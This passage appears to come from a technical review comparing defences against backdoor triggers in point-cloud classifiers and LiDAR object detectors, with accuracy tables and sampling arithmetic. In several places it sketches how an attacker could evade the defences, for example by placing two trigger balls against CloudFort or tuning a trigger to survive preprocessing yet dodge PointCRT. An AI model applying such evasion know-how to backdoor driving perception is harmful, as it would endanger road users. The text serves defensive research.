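An outlier filter ignores how the network responds to each point. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *PointCVaR*, use the trained network itself, backdoor included, to decide which points to delete. They define the risk of point i as

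rᵢ = ‖∂S / ∂xᵢ‖

where xᵢ is the point's position or its features at some layer of the network, and S combines the network's classification loss with a measure of how unevenly the points are spaced. The risk is high if a small change to the point would change S a lot. The method averages this value over several layers, after putting the layers on a common scale.

On a clean object, most points have low risk and a few have high risk. Noise and triggers add more high-risk points. The method is therefore designed to minimise the average risk among the riskiest points, known in finance as conditional value at risk. In practice, it deletes the 5% of points with the highest risk.

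The defence works best when it deletes points gradually. The standard version removes about 51 points from a 1,024-point cloud over 20 rounds, two or three at a time, and recalculates the risks each round. A faster version deletes 8% of the points at once. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 objects that carry a small ball trigger, after an attack with false labels. GDANet is another object classifier.

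| Network | No filter | Statistical outlier removal | Single pass | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.7% | 85.7% |
| DGCNN | 4.1% | 14.6% | 83.7% | 88.6% |
| PCT | 4.1% | 55.0% | 83.6% | 87.7% |
| GDANet | 4.1% | 37.3% | 87.6% | 88.7% |

These figures are accuracies, so higher is better for the defender. The 4.1% probably means the attack worked every time. If 100 of the 2,468 test objects belong to the target class, a network that gives every object the target label labels 4.1% of them correctly.

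PointNet may need so many rounds because of its critical points. Once the method deletes the critical points in the ball, others take their place, and only a new calculation can find them. With five rounds, accuracy reached only 35.8%. The other three networks combine information from neighbouring points, which probably spreads the risk across the whole ball and lets a single pass find it.

The method also helped against an attack that keeps the correct labels, raising PointNet's accuracy on triggered objects from 39.2% to 78.3%. Accuracy on clean objects was about 85% with 20 rounds and 88.5% with the single pass. Li, Lu and colleagues suggest that repeated deletion also removes points the network needs to recognise a clean object.

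The only backdoor trigger in these tests is a small sphere. A sphere with many more than 51 points might survive the deletions, and losing 5% of the points should barely affect a trigger that rotates or bends the cloud.

### Comparing predictions with parts of the cloud missing

Lan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CloudFort*, assume a defender who has only the backdoored classifier, with no training data and no clean examples. Their defence removes one region of the cloud at a time:

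1. Three planes cut the space around the object into eight regions. The defence makes eight copies of the cloud, each missing one region.
2. It repeats this with the planes turned 45 degrees about each of the three axes, which gives four groups and 32 copies.
3. The classifier labels every copy.
4. The defence treats the input as triggered if labels differ within three groups and there are at most three different labels overall, or if they differ within all four groups and there are at most four.
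5. For a triggered input, it returns the label whose count is closest to four. Otherwise it keeps the classifier's original answer.

The number four comes from the ideal case, in which a compact trigger lies in one region of each group. The four copies without the trigger get the true label, but the other 28 still contain it and get the attacker's label, so a majority vote would return that label.

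Lan and colleagues tested CloudFort on ModelNet40 against Xiang and colleagues' density-matched 32-point sphere. For seven of eight class pairs, the attack succeeded at most 14% of the time on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. Three of these pairs also appear in the earlier outlier filter tests. For those three on PointNet++, the attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time against the filter and 0% to 5% against CloudFort.

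The exception was an attack that made the networks classify cars as plants, which still succeeded 94%, 76% and 63% of the time on the three networks. Lan and colleagues suggest that the backdoored network represents cars and plants too similarly. Their evidence for this is thin, since the overlap they describe in a plot of the network's features is one car among the plants. On PointNet, the success rate was 6% when the target was flower pots and 18% when it was bathtubs.

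Clean accuracy with CloudFort was between 78.9% and 84.8%. On PointNet it was 79.4% to 82.3%. The attacked PointNets in the original study scored about 88.6% without a defence, so CloudFort may lower clean accuracy by six to nine points. False alarms probably account for part of this drop, because they lead the defence to replace the majority label with a rare one. A simpler version with one group of eight copies stopped the same seven attacks about as well, but its clean accuracy fell as low as 72.1%.

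An attacker who knows about CloudFort could put one ball in each of two opposite corners. Every copy would then contain at least one ball, so all 32 predictions might agree, and the defence would not detect the trigger. The two-sphere trigger in *STONE* already has roughly this form. A bend or a shift in intensity would also remain in every copy. Lan and colleagues do not test any of these triggers.

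CloudFort also states that PointCVaR has limited effect on backdoor triggers, but its experiments do not include PointCVaR, and the PointCVaR paper reports a large effect on a small ball-shaped trigger. Parsons and Li cite CloudFort for a similar statement about outlier filters in general.

### Voting over random samples

Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, do use a majority vote. Their defence draws 10,000 random samples from the cloud, usually with only 16 points each, and returns the most common prediction. It relies on most samples containing none of the attacker's points. If an attacker adds m points to an object with n points, the share of k-point samples without a trigger point is

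C(n, k) / C(n + m, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. For an object with 1,024 points, this gives:

| Points in each sample | Samples with none of 10 trigger points | Samples with none of 32 trigger points |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 53% | 13% |
| 32 | 73% | 37% |
| 16 | 86% | 61% |

If one trigger point is enough to activate the backdoor, a 32-point ball easily makes the target label win the vote with 64-point samples. With 16-point samples, the true label wins if the classifier recognises the object in at least about two thirds of the samples that contain no trigger point. Smaller samples therefore protect against larger triggers, but they also make objects harder to recognise.

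On ModelNet40 clouds of 2,048 points, PointGuard correctly classified 69.7% of test objects with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, that the label would stay the same however an attacker changed any 30 points. An undefended PointNet had 0% accuracy against a real attack that changed 30 points. The guarantee for changed points holds if the share of samples containing a changed point is less than half the winning label's lead over the runner-up. With 30 changed points and 16-point samples, that share is about 21%, so the lead has to exceed 42 percentage points.

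The certificate treats the trained classifier as fixed and limits only what an attacker can achieve by altering a new input. Because the proof works for any fixed classifier, it would apply even to a backdoored one. If the true label has a large enough lead on the clean object, adding a small ball cannot change the result. However, the certificate does not limit how far poisoned training data can reduce that lead or make the wrong label win on a clean object. The 69.7% comes from a test of altered inputs, not of poisoned training. Liu, Jia and Gong treat data poisoning as a separate problem and point to a defence that trains many classifiers on random samples of the training data.

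PointGuard also trains its classifier on small random samples, which could weaken a backdoor. If an object contains a ten-point ball as a trigger, only about 14% of its 16-point samples include any point from the ball. The rest would pair the false label with no trigger, which might keep the network from learning the backdoor but could also lower its accuracy. The PointGuard experiments do not test either effect. A rotation changes every point, so it falls outside any certificate that covers only a limited number of changed points.

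### Treating survival as a warning sign

Unusual robustness to corruption can reveal a trigger that survives preprocessing. *PointCRT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) corrupts each input in several ways, with increasing severity, and records how severe each corruption must be before the predicted label changes. A second classifier then checks these severity levels for unusual patterns. For example, if noise normally changes the label of a chair at the third level, an input still labelled "toilet" at the fifth is suspicious.

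*PointCRT* builds on *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), similar work on images by some of the same researchers. *PointCRT* reports that existing image detectors of this kind do not work well on point clouds. Its method reached an average AUC above 0.934, which means it rated a randomly chosen triggered input more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 93% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of triggered inputs it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was above 0.864.

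Such figures may still be too low for use in a car. Almost every object a car encounters is clean, so even a 5% false alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than correct ones. PointCRT also flags an input but does not recover its true label. Lan and colleagues add that it needs clean examples for comparison.

*Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* notes that PointCRT and STRIP both assume that triggers are robust. Making a trigger harder to erase helps it survive filters and random transformations, but could make it easier for PointCRT to detect. To avoid both removal and detection, an attacker would need a trigger that survives ordinary preprocessing but fails under stronger corruption, at about the level where predictions on clean samples also fail.

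### Transformations in front of a driving detector

The broadest comparison of such defences for driving concerns test-time attacks, in which an attacker alters a scene to fool a detector that has no backdoor. In *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) attacked eight detectors on KITTI and Waymo, another dataset of street scenes. They moved points by up to ten centimetres, deleted up to 2% of them, or added a few hundred. The defences included keeping a random 95% of the points, rotating the scene by 22.5 degrees, rounding coordinates to the nearest centimetre and removing outliers more than three standard deviations from the centre of a cluster.

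According to Parsons and Li's summary of the study, rotation was on average the strongest transformation against attackers who did not adapt. But simple transformations gave little protection once the attacker knew about them. An attacker who knows that the software will rotate the scene by 22.5 degrees can calculate the changes for the rotated scene instead.

In one of the study's experiments, the researchers moved points by up to ten centimetres to mislead the detector SECOND, then sorted them into voxels again. SECOND kept 93.8% of its normal precision because some points had crossed into other voxels, which disrupted the attack. Simply reversing the direction of every movement reduced the figure to 70.8% with voxels of 5 by 5 by 10 centimetres. With voxels of 20 by 20 by 40 centimetres, however, the reversed attack did no harm and the original one worked better. An attacker would therefore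 need to know the voxel size or try both directions.

Studies also disagree about whether voxels or pillars are safer. Zhang, Hou and Yuan found that the way PointPillars encodes its pillars makes it more vulnerable to moved points, whereas *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found large voxel-based detectors more vulnerable than pillar-based ones. The 2026 study also found recent detectors as vulnerable as older ones.

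These results probably overstate how well transformations defend against backdoors. A test-time attack depends on precise changes to one scene, so a small disturbance can spoil it, but a backdoored detector has learned its trigger from many scenes. Rotating the whole scene by 22.5 degrees turns a pedestrian and the trigger ball beside them together, so a detector that still recognises the pedestrian will probably still respond to the ball.

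### Pedestrians with only a few points

Filtering a whole street scene can also delete pedestrians the detector is meant to find. At the resolution of KITTI's scanner, a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall returns about 24 points at 40 metres and 11 at 60 metres. Waymo's harder test category consists of objects with five points or fewer.

The rule that exposes a small ball also applies to these pedestrians. With k = 20, each point on an 11-point pedestrian has only ten neighbours on the same person, so the filter takes the other ten from the road or the background. If those are far away, it may delete the pedestrian. A smaller k would keep the pedestrian but also many triggers. Keeping a random 95% of the points removes almost none of the pedestrian's points, but it also leaves about 30 points of a 32-point ball.

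The defences for single objects would need major changes to work on a scene of 100,000 points:

- PointCVaR's 5% would be 5,000 points. If the points with the most influence on a detector lie on road users, it could delete several distant pedestrians completely.
- PointGuard's 16-point samples would include any part of a 24-point pedestrian only about 0.4% of the time.
- CloudFort's missing region could contain whole cars and people. It also compares single labels, while a detector returns a varying number of boxes. Parsons and Li raise the same problem for PointCRT.

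This drawback is one reason why Parsons and Li expect the trigger in *MIRAGE* to survive filtering. They also point out that defences such as DUP-Net were built for clouds of a few thousand points. They call the behaviour of these defences in detection "largely uncharacterized" and test none of them against their trigger.

Parsons and Li's argument is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. The clusters they cite as able to pass a filter were density-matched spheres beside single objects, tested with k = 2. They did not design their own trigger to pass a filter, although its copied points should help it do so. They could test the argument by filtering their 200 triggered scenes, then measuring attack success and how many ordinary pedestrians and cyclists the detector still finds at each distance.
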